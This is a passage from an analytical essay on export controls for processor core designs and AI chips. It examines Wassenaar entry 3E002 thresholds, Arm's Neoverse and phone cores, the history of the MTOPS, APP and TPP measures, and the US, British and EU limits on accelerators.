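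Two other parts of the entry support the same reading. The first is its reference to IEEE 754, which since 2008 has listed fused multiply-add as a separate operation, alongside addition and multiplication. This is only suggestive, because the entry relies on the standard just for the meaning of "floating-point". The second is paragraph c, which counts "multiply-accumulate results", so the multiplication and addition clearly make one result there. It would be odd for paragraph b to count the same pair twice, although someone could reply that the drafters mentioned multiply-accumulates in paragraph c because they had to, and left them out of paragraph b because they wanted to count each operation.

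The case for counting a multiply-add as two comes mostly from custom. Chip makers' datasheets normally count it as two operations, and so do the measures that governments use for larger machines. The formula for TPP includes a factor of two for this reason. Adjusted peak performance (APP), which the United States adopted through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counts floating-point additions and multiplications, so a fused instruction contributes one of each. An engineer used to calculating APP might well count the same way under paragraph b, although that paragraph's limit is based on "operation results" rather than operations.

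A better argument for counting a fused multiply-add as two results is that counting it as one treats equally capable cores differently. Intel's Sandy Bridge processors, from 2011, had no fused instruction. Each core could complete four 64-bit additions and four separate 64-bit multiplications per cycle, which is eight results on any reading. The N2 also performs four additions and four multiplications per cycle, but as four fused multiply-adds, so counting each as one gives a total of four. It is hard to see why the older core should be considered more sensitive than the N2.

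Counting a multiply-add as one result seems the better reading. Counting it as two would set the limit very low for a control on high performance. Arm has put two 128-bit vector pipes in its mid-range phone cores for years, and all of these cores would then need an export licence. A firm that wants certainty would need a ruling from its own government, and no regulator appears to have published one.

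### 16-bit multiply-accumulates

Paragraph c concerns signal processing, such as filtering sound or separating a radio channel from its neighbours. A filter multiplies each incoming sample by a fixed number and adds the product to a running total, so its speed depends on how many of these multiply-accumulate operations the processor can finish per cycle. The limit is eight, with 16-bit fixed-point numbers. The Wassenaar states raised it from four, a change the Federal Register attributes to advances in digital signal processing.

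A fixed-point number has a set number of digits after the point. In a common 16-bit format, the processor stores a fraction as a whole number 32,768 times as large, so 0.5 becomes 16,384 and 0.25 becomes 8,192. Multiplying the stored numbers gives 134,217,728, and dividing by 32,768 gives 4,096, which stands for 0.125. The division takes little computation because it only shifts the bits 15 places.

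A technical note excludes "integer-only formats", which have no fractional part. This matters a great deal for many AI chips, which perform huge numbers of integer multiply-accumulates. The distinction is awkward in engineering terms because integer and fixed-point multiplication use the same multiplier circuit and differ only in the shift and the rounding. A programmer can run a fixed-point filter on integer instructions by adding up the full products and shifting once at the end. Whether these instructions count would then depend on what the designers intended, and the phrase "designed to perform" gives some support for considering their intent.

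Arm's vector instructions include a multiply-accumulate that is clearly fixed-point, with the shift and rounding built in. A 128-bit pipe handles eight 16-bit numbers at once. Only one of the N2's two pipes has the necessary multiplier, so the N2 can start one of these instructions per cycle and complete eight results, again exactly the limit. It would have exceeded the old limit of four. In LLVM's model of the V2, two of the four pipes can run the instruction, which gives 16 results per cycle. Paragraph c therefore separates the N2 from the V2, as paragraph b does, regardless of how one counts a floating-point multiply-add.

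### Older manufacturing processes

The entry excludes technology for cores that are made with a process of 0.130 µm (130 nanometres) or larger and have no more than five metal layers, the levels of wiring above the transistors. Leading factories introduced 130-nanometre processes around 2001, so the exclusion covers only old or deliberately simple manufacturing. A similar note to 3E001 allows no more than three metal layers.

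The exclusion suits a physical layout much better than RTL. A layout for a 180-nanometre process with five metal layers would qualify, even if the core completed eight 64-bit results per cycle. The RTL for the same core isn't tied to any process or number of layers, so if the customer could use it to make a 3-nanometre chip, the firm would have trouble arguing that the core "uses" 130-nanometre technology. A contractual promise to use only an old process might help with an export licence application, but the customer could still use the RTL with a newer one.

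The number of layers can also be in doubt. SkyWater, an American chip manufacturer, has a 130-nanometre process with five metal layers and a further layer of short local connections beneath them. It isn't clear whether this counts as five layers or six under the note.

### Multimedia extensions

The last exclusion, for technology for "multimedia extensions", could exempt most of what the entry controls. Neither the entry nor its notes define the term. In the computer industry, it usually refers to vector instructions that manufacturers added to general-purpose processors to handle sound, pictures and video. The best-known early example is Intel's MMX instructions of 1997.

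The exclusion originally applied only to the signal-processing limit in paragraph c. The Federal Register explains that the states extended it to all of 3E002 because processors other than signal processors, "such as in x86 processors", also had multimedia extensions. (x86 is the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's processors.) This suggests that "multimedia extensions" has a broad meaning. Video and sound hardly ever need 64-bit floating-point numbers, so an exclusion for purely multimedia circuits would exempt almost nothing from paragraph b. The exclusion matters there only if the term also covers general vector instructions, such as those that modern x86 processors use for most of their floating-point arithmetic.

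The broad reading would leave paragraph b covering almost no cores. Without vector instructions, each pipe produces one 64-bit result per cycle instead of two or more. A core would then need at least five floating-point pipes to cross the limit, and very few have that many. The exclusion would also be hard to apply to the files themselves. Arm's cores use the same pipes for vector instructions and ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a firm couldn't remove the "multimedia" circuits and leave the rest working.

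Arm's own descriptions support something in between. Slides from Arm (2019) associate Neon with "media & DSP workloads" (DSP is digital signal processing) and the original SVE with high-performance computing. SVE2, the version in the V2 and later cores, was meant to serve both. Arm's *Introducing SVE2* (2021) lists multimedia among SVE2's uses, along with computer vision, genomics and databases. Neon could reasonably be called a multimedia extension and the original SVE a scientific one. On that view, the exclusion doesn't help the V1, whose SVE instructions alone produce eight results per cycle. SVE2 could be classified either way, but a general-purpose extension with some multimedia instructions is not obviously a "multimedia extension".

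The exclusion and the multiply-add question interact. The next table gives the 64-bit count in paragraph b for each combination of readings.

| Vector instructions | Fused multiply-add | N2 | V1 and V2 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count | One result | 4 | 8 | Only the V cores are over |
| Count | Two results | 8 | 16 | All are over |
| Excluded as multimedia | One result | 2 | 4 | None is over |
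| Excluded as multimedia | Two results | 4 | 8 | Only the V cores are over |

Arm says that its V series crosses an export-control threshold, but it doesn't name the entry. Identifying it as 3E002 is an inference from the arithmetic. The usual explanation, in the top row, is that vector instructions count and a multiply-add is one result, so the limit of four falls neatly between the two series. This is also the most natural reading of the text.

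Other readings also fit. The bottom row divides the cores in the same place, although it is hard to imagine a firm choosing both its very generous view of the exclusion and its strict view of the multiply-add. The V2 could also cross the threshold under paragraph c. If the threshold is in 3E002 and the N series is within it, Arm's position seems to rule out the second row, because counting vector instructions and treating each multiply-add as two results would put the N2 over the limit as well.

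### Phone cores with equally wide vector units

Arm's fastest phone cores are a difficult case for any explanation based on 3E002. The Cortex-X2, a phone core described in a guide by Arm (2021), has four 128-bit vector pipes, the same as the Neoverse V2. The two are similar because Arm develops its V cores alongside its fastest phone cores, and they share much of their design. The newer Cortex-X925 has six such pipes, so it can do 12 multiply-adds per cycle with 64-bit numbers if every pipe can start one, and still eight if only four can.

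In May 2025 Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, introduced the XRING O1, a phone chip of its own design with two X925 cores. Xiaomi's engineers had to integrate the cores into the chip, so they must have received the design files in some form. If eight results per cycle put the V2 over the limit, they should also put the X925 over it. Different entries apply to the finished chip because it is hardware.

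The multimedia exclusion does not distinguish phone cores from server cores, even though phones spend so much of their time on video, sound and pictures. It depends on the technology, not on the product that contains it. The X925 and the V2 both have Neon and SVE2, so if those count as multimedia extensions in a phone, they also count in a server. Excluding the vector instructions could even put the phone core over the limit while the server core stays within it. With one result from each pipe, the X925 could reach six, while the V2 would be at four.

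Perhaps Xiaomi received a version with slower 64-bit arithmetic. Phones have little use for it, so a designer could halve the rate without most owners noticing. There is no evidence that Arm did this. A benchmark like the one the University of Jena ran on Nvidia's Grace processor, which has Neoverse V2 cores, could check this fairly easily. It keeps every pipe busy with multiply-adds and counts how many finish per cycle. A result above four on one of the phone's X925 cores would rule this explanation out.

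It seems more likely that both cores are over the limit and that somebody had an export licence. A government could reasonably approve a core for a consumer phone and refuse an equally fast one for a server, since a buyer can combine thousands of server chips into a supercomputer.

Alternatively, the threshold that Arm has in mind for the V series may come from a rule other than 3E002, such as one about servers or supercomputers that doesn't cover phones. In that case, the division between the N and V series wouldn't show how Arm counts a multiply-add. No published source appears to settle how Arm or the British government classifies the X925, or whether anyone obtained an export licence to send it to Xiaomi.

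## Why a design can be controlled when the finished chip is not

Xiaomi's phone chip can be exported to most countries without a licence, but the design of the Cortex-X925 cores inside it probably can't. Wassenaar's control lists once set speed limits for both chips and designs. In the early 2000s, the member states removed the limit for chips but kept the one for designs.

### How the speed limit for chips disappeared

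In 2000, the lists measured a processor by its composite theoretical performance, a peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). That December, the Wassenaar states agreed to raise the limit for general-purpose microprocessors from 3,500 to 6,500 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (2001) brought the new limit into American rules the following April, citing "technological advances and controllability factors". Controllability presumably refers to how hard it is to track a product that many shops sell.

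The United States was also loosening its rules for civilian buyers in Country Group D:1, the countries that it considers a national security concern, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised Microprocessor Export Rules Announced by Commerce Department* (2000) reported an increase from 3,500 to 4,500 MTOPS. This increase was probably in the speed of chip that these buyers could receive without an individual licence, because the limit on the control list was still 3,500 MTOPS the next year. In March 2002, the government raised the level for these buyers to 12,000 MTOPS, except in North Korea (Federal Register, 2002).

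By then, the Wassenaar states had agreed, at a meeting in February 2002, to remove the speed limit. The United States followed in January 2003. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors* (2003) explains that manufacturers sold these chips in very large volumes, through many channels, for products such as PCs and mobile phones. Chips were also getting faster so quickly that officials had to keep changing the limit. The Bureau wanted to avoid "expending limited export control resources on mass market items". The notice still gives cruise missiles, radar and electronic warfare as examples of the chips' military uses.

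### What still applies to finished chips

The speed limit was one of three tests in paragraph 3A001.a.3, the hardware entry for microprocessors. Another test covered chips with fast direct links to other processors, which are useful in parallel computers. American officials had tried to remove that test but could not get unanimous agreement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Microprocessor Technology Eligible for Export Under License Exception* (2004).

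It has since been removed as well. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) limits the paragraph to microprocessors that are made from a compound semiconductor and run faster than 40 MHz, and later revisions appear to have kept this wording. A compound semiconductor, such as gallium arsenide, combines two or more elements. Phones, PCs and servers use silicon processors, which the paragraph doesn't cover at any speed. Other paragraphs of 3A001 cover chips that withstand radiation or extreme temperatures.

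When the United States dropped the speed limit, it added a rule about military customers. The current text is *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It covers 32-bit and larger microprocessors that perform at least five billion floating-point operations per second (5 GFLOPS). An exporter needs a licence to send one to a D:1 country if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that it is for a military use or a military user. Military users include national police forces and intelligence agencies. The Bureau can also impose the requirement by notifying the exporter, and it reviews applications with a presumption of refusal.

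The 5 GFLOPS threshold is low enough that almost every current phone or PC processor exceeds it. For example, a core with one 128-bit vector pipe can do two 64-bit multiply-adds per cycle, usually counted as four operations, so it reaches 8 GFLOPS at 2 GHz. However, the rule doesn't affect sales to ordinary civilian buyers.

Since December 2014, the rule has also covered technology and software for developing or producing such chips. A firm under American rules therefore needs a licence to send a phone core to a Chinese military customer, even if the core exceeds no limit in 3E002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of the Microprocessor Military End-Use and End-User Control* (2014) describes the aim as preventing exports that might contribute to "destabilizing military capabilities".

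### Why the limit on designs stayed

In 2003, entry 3E002 covered the technology for any processor of 32 bits or more above 530 MTOPS. The last limit on the chips themselves had been about 12 times higher. Companies had asked the US government to bring the limits on technology into line with those on equipment, so that they could share designs with foreign engineers in their American and overseas offices. In *Computer Technology and Software, and Microprocessor Technology Eligible for Export or Reexport* (2003), the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed partly relaxing the controls and invited comments.

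It received eleven responses. The companies that gave figures were making chips rated at 2,700 to 24,170 MTOPS, so even the slowest was rated at five times the limit for designs. Many respondents wanted to replace the limit with a rule about military customers, like the one for chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security refused, mainly because the other Wassenaar states had not agreed to a change. Processor technology was on the arrangement's Sensitive List, a shorter list of items the states watch more closely. The Bureau said it was there because it was useful for "producing and developing conventional arms". That is a reason to control designs, but the Bureau had said much the same about the military uses of chips.

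Computers had a similar gap, with a Wassenaar limit of 28,000 MTOPS for computer technology and 190,000 for the computers themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Computer Technology and Software Eligible for Export Under License Exception* (2004) says that the arrangement commonly treats the technology as "more sensitive in nature than hardware", but again gives little explanation.

The Bureau relaxed its rules on deemed exports because few other Wassenaar states had such rules. After a background review, an American firm could show a Chinese engineer in its US office the design of a processor rated at up to 40,000 MTOPS. But it needed a licence to email the same files to its office in Beijing if the processor was rated above 530 MTOPS.

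In December 2006, the Wassenaar states agreed to replace the 530 MTOPS limit with tests of vector, floating-point and multiply-accumulate performance, which are the basis of the present entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2006 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2007) added these tests to American rules in November 2007. The stated reason for the change was to remove the last references to the old measure, and the document gave no new argument for controlling designs more strictly than chips.

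### The case for controlling designs

No official notice gives the full argument for controlling a design but not the finished chip, though the reasons officials gave suggest what it might be. The general idea is older than Wassenaar. In 1976, a Pentagon advisory panel led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the United States should focus on protecting design and manufacturing know-how rather than finished products.

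The argument for controlling a processor's design but not the finished chip assumes that the design lets a buyer make more chips, that the buyer can adapt the design for military use, that governments can contain design files but not mass-market chips, and that speed is a workable sign of military value.

### Making more chips

A customer with the RTL can have as many chips made as a factory will produce, even after the supplier's government stops deliveries, while a customer who buys 10,000 finished chips has only those. When the chips are freely on sale, either customer can order more, so the design is mainly valuable in case that supply is cut off.

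But the customer still needs a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, and very few foundries can make the most advanced ones. A government that controls access to those foundries could prevent production without controlling the design.

This objection is good if the buyer needs the latest manufacturing process, but weaker if an older one will do. The buyer can use the same RTL with an older process, although the core will be larger, slower and less efficient. If the clock falls from 3.7 GHz to 2.5 GHz, for example, the buyer needs about 50% more cores to reach the same peak speed. The buyer can also keep the files until a better foundry becomes available.

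### Adapting the design

Someone who buys a chip can program it but can't change its circuits. With the RTL, an engineer could add protection against errors caused by radiation. The engineer could also save space and power, which are scarce in a missile, by putting the core on the same chip as a radar's signal-processing circuits or removing parts that the weapon doesn't need.

Military customers often don't need to change anything, though. The Bureau's examples of military uses in 2003 all involved ordinary general-purpose chips.

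The premise also fits 3E002 rather badly. A core that completes two 64-bit results per cycle is at least as easy to modify as one that completes eight, and may well suit a missile better, yet it falls below the entry's limit. The entry also covers the physical layout of a fast core, which is very hard to modify. The ability to adapt a design is a reason to control RTL generally, but it doesn't explain why only fast cores should be controlled.

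### Keeping track of design files

A chip maker may sell millions of chips through distributors and never learn who uses them. A design firm has far fewer customers, and each has a contract, a confidentiality agreement and a record of what it received. Requiring permission for each delivery of a design is therefore much more practical than requiring it for each sale of a chip.

Files are easier to copy than chips, and a government can't get a stolen design back. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2004 that it was "not naive" about other countries' efforts to obtain chip technology. This was one reason it set an upper limit on the designs that firms could show to foreign engineers in the United States.

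The control also achieves little if a customer can get an equivalent design elsewhere. A few companies argued this in their comments on the 2003 proposal. One pointed out that graphics chips contained the same basic elements as microprocessors, and estimated that a then-current one would score about 50,000 MTOPS. No multinational control applied to graphics chips, so a country could obtain their technology and "simply re-package it as a microprocessor".

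The Bureau replied that if this were so simple, countries would be making their own processors instead of buying American ones. It added that pieces of technology from different sources would not provide enough knowledge to make a high-quality processor.

The second point seems right, and it helps explain why a complete core from a design firm is so valuable. The first is less convincing, because a country might buy American chips for their price or software even if it could design its own. The reply is also weaker now that engineers can download complete open-source cores. A control on designs can still have some effect, but only to the extent that the controlled core is better than what the customer could get without permission.

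### Speed as a sign of military value

When the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted adjusted peak performance (APP) for computers in 2006, it said that vector systems had significantly more value for national security than other systems. It considered 64-bit floating-point speed the most meaningful way to tell them apart, whereas the old MTOPS formula overweighted arithmetic on short numbers. The present version of 3E002 dates from the same year and also uses vector units and 64-bit results as criteria, so it probably rests on similar reasoning.

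In their comments on the rules for designs, the companies called performance limits "unsuited" to general-purpose technologies that advance quickly. They expected chips to reach 160,000 to 400,000 MTOPS within three years, and one forecast was for 1,000,000 within seven, nearly 1,900 times the limit for designs. A fixed limit therefore ends up covering ordinary products. The states can raise it, but they need a consensus each time.

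Counting results per cycle makes the limit go out of date more slowly, because a faster clock no longer brings a core closer to it. The limit still goes out of date, though, because designers also make cores wider. For example, Arm's fastest phone cores now have at least as many vector pipes as its V-series server cores.

A processor's speed is also a poor guide to how a customer will use it. Weather forecasters and nuclear weapons laboratories both want fast 64-bit arithmetic, while the computer in a missile may need very little of it. This is the best argument for the end-use rules that the companies preferred.

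An end-use rule depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer who receives a design for one chip can reuse it in a different chip years later. Under a speed limit, the exporter must apply for a licence before sending a fast core, even if the customer seems harmless, and officials can then ask how it will be used. A speed limit therefore seems defensible for choosing which sales officials should examine, though it is a poor guide to which ones they should refuse.

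### The AGI CPU

Arm's own server chip shows how much the two sets of rules now differ. In March 2026, Arm announced the AGI CPU, its first production chip in more than 35 years of business (Awad, 2026, *Arm AGI CPU 重磅发布*). It has up to 136 Neoverse V3 cores, according to Techzine's *Arm launches 136 core AGI CPU for data centers*. All About Circuits reports that it runs at up to 3.7 GHz and is made on a 3-nanometre process.

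On the most natural reading of 3E002, the V3's design is over the limit because it can perform eight 64-bit multiply-adds per cycle. The whole chip has a theoretical peak of about 8,050 GFLOPS (136 × 8 × 2 × 3.7 billion operations per second, counting each multiply-add as two operations). That is about 1,600 times the threshold in the American military end-use rule, but 3A001.a.3 does not cover the chip because it is made of silicon.

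| | Neoverse V3 design | Finished AGI CPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wassenaar entry for processors | 3E002 | 3A001.a.3 |
| Relevant test | More than four 64-bit results per cycle | Compound semiconductor, above 40 MHz |
| Result | Eight, over the limit | Silicon, outside the entry |
| Civilian buyer in China | Licence needed | No licence needed under this entry |
| Military buyer in China, under American rules | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |

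So the finished chip can apparently go to civilian customers in countries to which the core design can't be exported without permission. Other rules could still apply to the chip, such as the information security entries in category 5, which cover some microprocessors with encryption functions, or the separate limits for computers and AI chips. Arm doesn't appear to have published its classification of the AGI CPU.

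The chip already has Chinese customers. Caixin's *ARM的自研AI CPU获联想、字节跳动两大中国客户 智能体时代CPU格局如何变化？* (2026) names Lenovo and ByteDance, and Arm (2026) had earlier listed Lenovo among the companies taking orders for systems based on the chip. This fits the reading in the table but doesn't confirm it, because both companies also operate outside China and could use or sell the chips there. Few chips may have been delivered so far. Wang's *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* (2026) reported in July that Arm was preparing to ship the chip by the end of the year. Caixin reports that Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, said in the same month that the first units had reached several customers.

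Suppose ByteDance bought 10,000 of the largest version for a data centre in China. It would have 1.36 million V3 cores, and neither processor entry would require an export licence. A Chinese chip designer that wanted the RTL to put a single V3 core in a test chip would need a licence. ByteDance would have far more computing power, but it couldn't change the cores, combine them with its own circuits on one chip, or ask a foundry to make more if Arm stopped selling them.

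Haas said Arm's biggest reason for selling chips was requests from its partners. The AGI CPU also gives Arm something to offer customers who want the V3's performance but might not get permission to receive its design.

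## Limits on computers and AI chips that also reach designs

The finished AGI CPU falls outside the Wassenaar entry for microprocessors, but separate limits apply to whole computers and to AI chips. These limits are set for hardware, and each has a matching control on technology. A design firm can therefore need an export licence because of the machine its customer is building, even if the core is within every limit in 3E002.

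Adjusted peak performance (APP), the Wassenaar measure for computers, counts only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Total processing performance (TPP), the American measure for AI chips, also counts arithmetic on the shorter numbers that AI models use. A chip can therefore have a very high TPP and an APP close to zero.

### How adjusted peak performance works

The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* records complaints from the computer industry and others that the old MTOPS measure no longer reflected rapid innovation. Some critics wanted a measure in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. The Wassenaar states agreed on one in December 2005:

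APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the peak speed of one processor in teraflops, calculated by multiplying its operations per cycle by its clock speed. W is a weight that depends on the type of processor. The formula multiplies each processor's R by its W and adds the results for all *n* processors in the computer, giving a total in weighted teraflops (WT). Only additions and multiplications of 64-bit or longer floating-point numbers count, so a processor that can't do these operations adds nothing to the total.

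The weight is 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for any other processor. A vector processor must have instructions that do several calculations at once on rows of 64-bit numbers, at least two vector functional units, and at least eight vector registers of at least 64 elements each. This definition is stricter than the vector test in 3E002.

| | Vector test in 3E002.a | Vector test in APP |
| --- | --- | --- |
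| Length of each number | At least 32 bits | At least 64 bits |
| Elements in each register | At least 32 | At least 64 |
| Shortest register that passes | 1,024 bits | 4,096 bits |

Arm's SVE registers can be at most 2,048 bits long, which is too short for a processor that relies on SVE to get the 0.9 weight in an APP calculation. NEC's SX-Aurora processors have far longer registers and qualify for that weight. A core with 2,048-bit SVE registers would meet the register test in 3E002 but still get the lower APP weight.

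The formula combines processors that work at the same time and share memory, meaning one processor can read another's memory directly through the hardware. It doesn't combine computers joined by an ordinary network, so a data centre with 10,000 networked servers counts as 10,000 separate computers, however closely they work together on one problem.

### A server chip measured against the limits

Amazon's Graviton3 has 64 Neoverse V1 cores that run at 2.6 GHz. Each core performs eight multiply-adds per cycle, which count as 16 operations under APP.

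64 × 16 × 2.6 billion = 2.66 trillion operations per second, or 2.66 teraflops

2.66 × 0.3 = 0.80 WT

Entry 4A003.b covers computers above an APP limit, and the next paragraph covers circuit boards that combine processors so that their total APP exceeds it. The limit was originally 0.75 WT, which a computer with a single Graviton3 processor would have exceeded. The Wassenaar states have since raised it to more than 90 times that level.

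| Year of the Wassenaar decision | Limit in 4A003.b | 64-core chips sharing memory needed to exceed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 0.75 WT | 1 |
| 2009 | 1.5 WT | 2 |
| 2011 | 3 WT | 4 |
| 2013 | 8 WT | 11 |
| 2014 | 12.5 WT | 16 |
| 2015 | 16 WT | 21 |
| 2017 | 29 WT | 37 |
| 2021 | 70 WT | 88 |

The United States adopts these increases through separate rules, including a Bureau of Industry and Security rule for the 2009 decision and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* for the 2015 decision. American law requires the President to report to Congress before the limit for computers goes up. This is probably why the rule for the 2021 decisions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) took effect in February 2023 but delayed the change to 4A003.

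### When the limit for computers reaches a design

The performance limit for technology and software is lower than the limit for computers. Entry 4E001 covers technology for developing or producing a computer above 24 WT, and 4D001 covers software specially designed for the same purposes. Both limits were a small fraction of 1 WT when the states introduced APP, and the 2021 decision raised them from 15 to 24 WT. The information needed to develop a 40 WT computer can therefore require an export licence even though the computer is within the hardware limit.

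A powerful computer inside another product is sometimes exempt from 4A003. If a medical scanner can't work without its computer, and the computer isn't the scanner's main element, the scanner's classification applies to both. This exception doesn't extend to technology, so the computer's design data still comes under 4E001 even if the scanner can be exported freely.

However, 4E001 rarely matters to a firm that licenses server cores. The largest AGI CPU has a peak of about 8.05 teraflops, or 2.4 WT. A computer would need ten of these chips sharing memory to exceed the limit for technology and 29 to exceed the limit for hardware, but most servers have only one or two processor chips. On the most natural reading of 3E002, the core design already exceeds that entry's limit, however many cores a chip has.

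If a customer did plan a machine with ten such chips, it isn't obvious which part of the design would be "required" technology. Each core is the same as one in a small server. The machine exceeds 24 WT because of the circuitry that lets cores on different chips share memory, so a firm that licenses that circuitry has more reason to worry about 4E001 than one that licenses only the core.

Accelerators, chips built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic, reach the limit much sooner. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second with its matrix units, or 20 WT at the 0.3 weight. Two H100s sharing memory come to 40 WT, between the limits for technology and hardware, and four come to 80 WT, above both.

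But the H100's successors show why APP is a poor measure of a chip's AI performance. Nvidia's B300 has far more computing power for AI models than the H100 but only a little over one teraflop of 64-bit performance, because its designers gave most of the chip's space to circuits for low-precision numbers. Its APP is about 0.4 WT, half that of the 64-core Graviton3.

### Total processing performance

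The United States introduced entry 3A090 for AI chips in October 2022 and substantially rewrote it a year later. It measures a chip by its TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates the chip can perform per second, and the factor of two is there because each one consists of a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. The calculation adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip. If the chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

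The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 at either length. The B300's TPP is at least 36,000.

Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. TPP is based on the speed for dense calculations, which don't use this shortcut. For the H100, using the sparse figure would give twice the correct TPP.

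Entry 3A090 also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in nearly all recent advanced chips, counts towards the area.) The limits from the 2023 revision are:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
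| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

A chip below 4,800 is exempt if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. The published summary of the November 2026 rule includes no change to these figures.

Performance density makes it harder to avoid the limit by dividing a large chip into several small ones. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 mm², so its density is 6.04. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, below the 4,800 limit, but the same density, so 3A090.a would still cover it. Without the density test, a buyer could order twice as many of the smaller chip.

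Chip makers can design chips to stay below these limits too. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Reaching either threshold would have put it in 3A090.b. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 anyway, so a design within the published limits can still come under control at short notice.

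### How entry 3E001 extends the limit to designs

The American version of 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing chips in 3A090, subject to the usual "required" test. For an AI chip, the technology most clearly responsible for a high TPP is the design of the multiply-accumulate units and the circuits that supply them with data. A general-purpose controller on the same chip contributes little or nothing to its TPP.

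Unlike the limits in 3E002, TPP depends on clock speed, and performance density also depends on the layout, but RTL fixes neither the clock speed nor the layout. Suppose a firm licenses the RTL for an accelerator with 131,072 units that each complete one 8-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle. At 1 GHz, its TPP is 131,072 × 2 × 8 × 1 billion, divided by a trillion, or about 2,097. The next table shows how the American limits would treat data centre chips that different customers might make from this RTL.

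| Clock speed | TPP | Chip of 400 mm² | Chip of 800 mm² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GHz | 2,097 | 3A090.b (density 5.2) | Outside (density 2.6) |
| 1.5 GHz | 3,146 | 3A090.a (density 7.9) | 3A090.b (density 3.9) |
| 2.5 GHz | 5,243 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

So the same files could lead to a controlled chip or an uncontrolled one. The customer might even leave part of a chip empty to lower its density. A firm can't be sure of avoiding control by pointing to the slowest version, because required technology remains controlled even when it can also be used for unlisted products. The physical layout is easier to classify because it fixes the area and largely determines the clock speed.

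Designs for graphics processors and AI accelerators, which Arm and other firms license, are much more likely to reach the thresholds in 3A090 than Arm's server cores, which are not the entry's main target. The lowest TPP threshold in the entry is 1,600. Arm's AGI CPU has a TPP of about 515, counting only its 64-bit multiply-adds. If all four vector pipes in each core can also start an 8-bit matrix instruction every cycle, with 32 multiply-accumulates per instruction, its TPP is about 1,030.

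### The British and EU limits

Britain adopted its own controls on advanced computing in May 2025, bringing its list closer to those of its partners. Paragraph 3A501.a.16 covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The formula is the same as the American one, but the limit is 25% higher and there is no test for performance density. Even a whole A100 would be below the British limit.

The UK government's technical note gives two examples of performance that would meet the limit of 6,000, but the second is wrong. The first, 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, gives 6,000 (750 × 8). The second, 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, gives only 4,800 (300 × 16) and should be 375 trillion. The American note uses the same 300 trillion to illustrate its limit of 4,800, so the UK drafters probably copied both examples from it and updated only the first.

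This could affect a real classification. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is above the figure in the second example, but its TPP is only 4,992. The limit in the entry itself should prevail over an arithmetic error in a note, but a firm with a design in this range would be wise to ask the government first.

The British control may also extend to design data. Entry 3E001 has traditionally covered technology for everything in group 3A, not just the Wassenaar items in 3A001. On that wording, RTL for an accelerator above the limit would be controlled without a special entry for AI chip designs. Clock speed would be as uncertain as under American rules, but nobody would need to estimate the chip's area. In the example above, the chip would have to run at about 2.9 GHz to reach 6,000, which is fast for an accelerator.

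The EU followed in November 2025, when the 500-series controls in its new annex took effect. They include advanced computing chips, and the EU appears to use the same TPP limit as Britain. Design firms in France and Germany now face the same control. In 2024, both countries had put some of the items now in the 500 series, such as quantum computers, on national lists.

A new control could affect how design firms work even if their own designs are uncontrolled. Before a chip is made, engineers often test its RTL on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange. The British entry 3A502.i covers boards and other equipment whose FPGAs have at least 1.8 million lookup-table inputs in total. Lookup tables are the small blocks that stand in for logic gates. A board with two FPGAs, each with 150,000 six-input tables, just meets this threshold. The largest FPGAs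 for testing processor designs have millions of such tables, so a firm could need a licence to send its test board to a foreign customer even if the RTL running on it needs none.

### Why states acted without a Wassenaar agreement

The simplest explanation is Russia's veto. The SIPRI account mentioned earlier is the best published evidence that a member blocked proposals. The states keep their negotiations confidential, so there is no public record of who opposed which text.

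The numbering of the British list is circumstantial evidence that Britain wrote the new controls with Wassenaar in mind. The numbered paragraphs in 3A001.a end at 14, and those in 3A501.a begin at 15. The new entry for chip-making equipment, 3B501, marks several paragraphs "Not used" where 3B001 already uses the same letter. The new text could therefore fit into the Wassenaar entries with hardly any renumbering. For now, 3A001 carries the code W for Wassenaar, but 3A501 does not.

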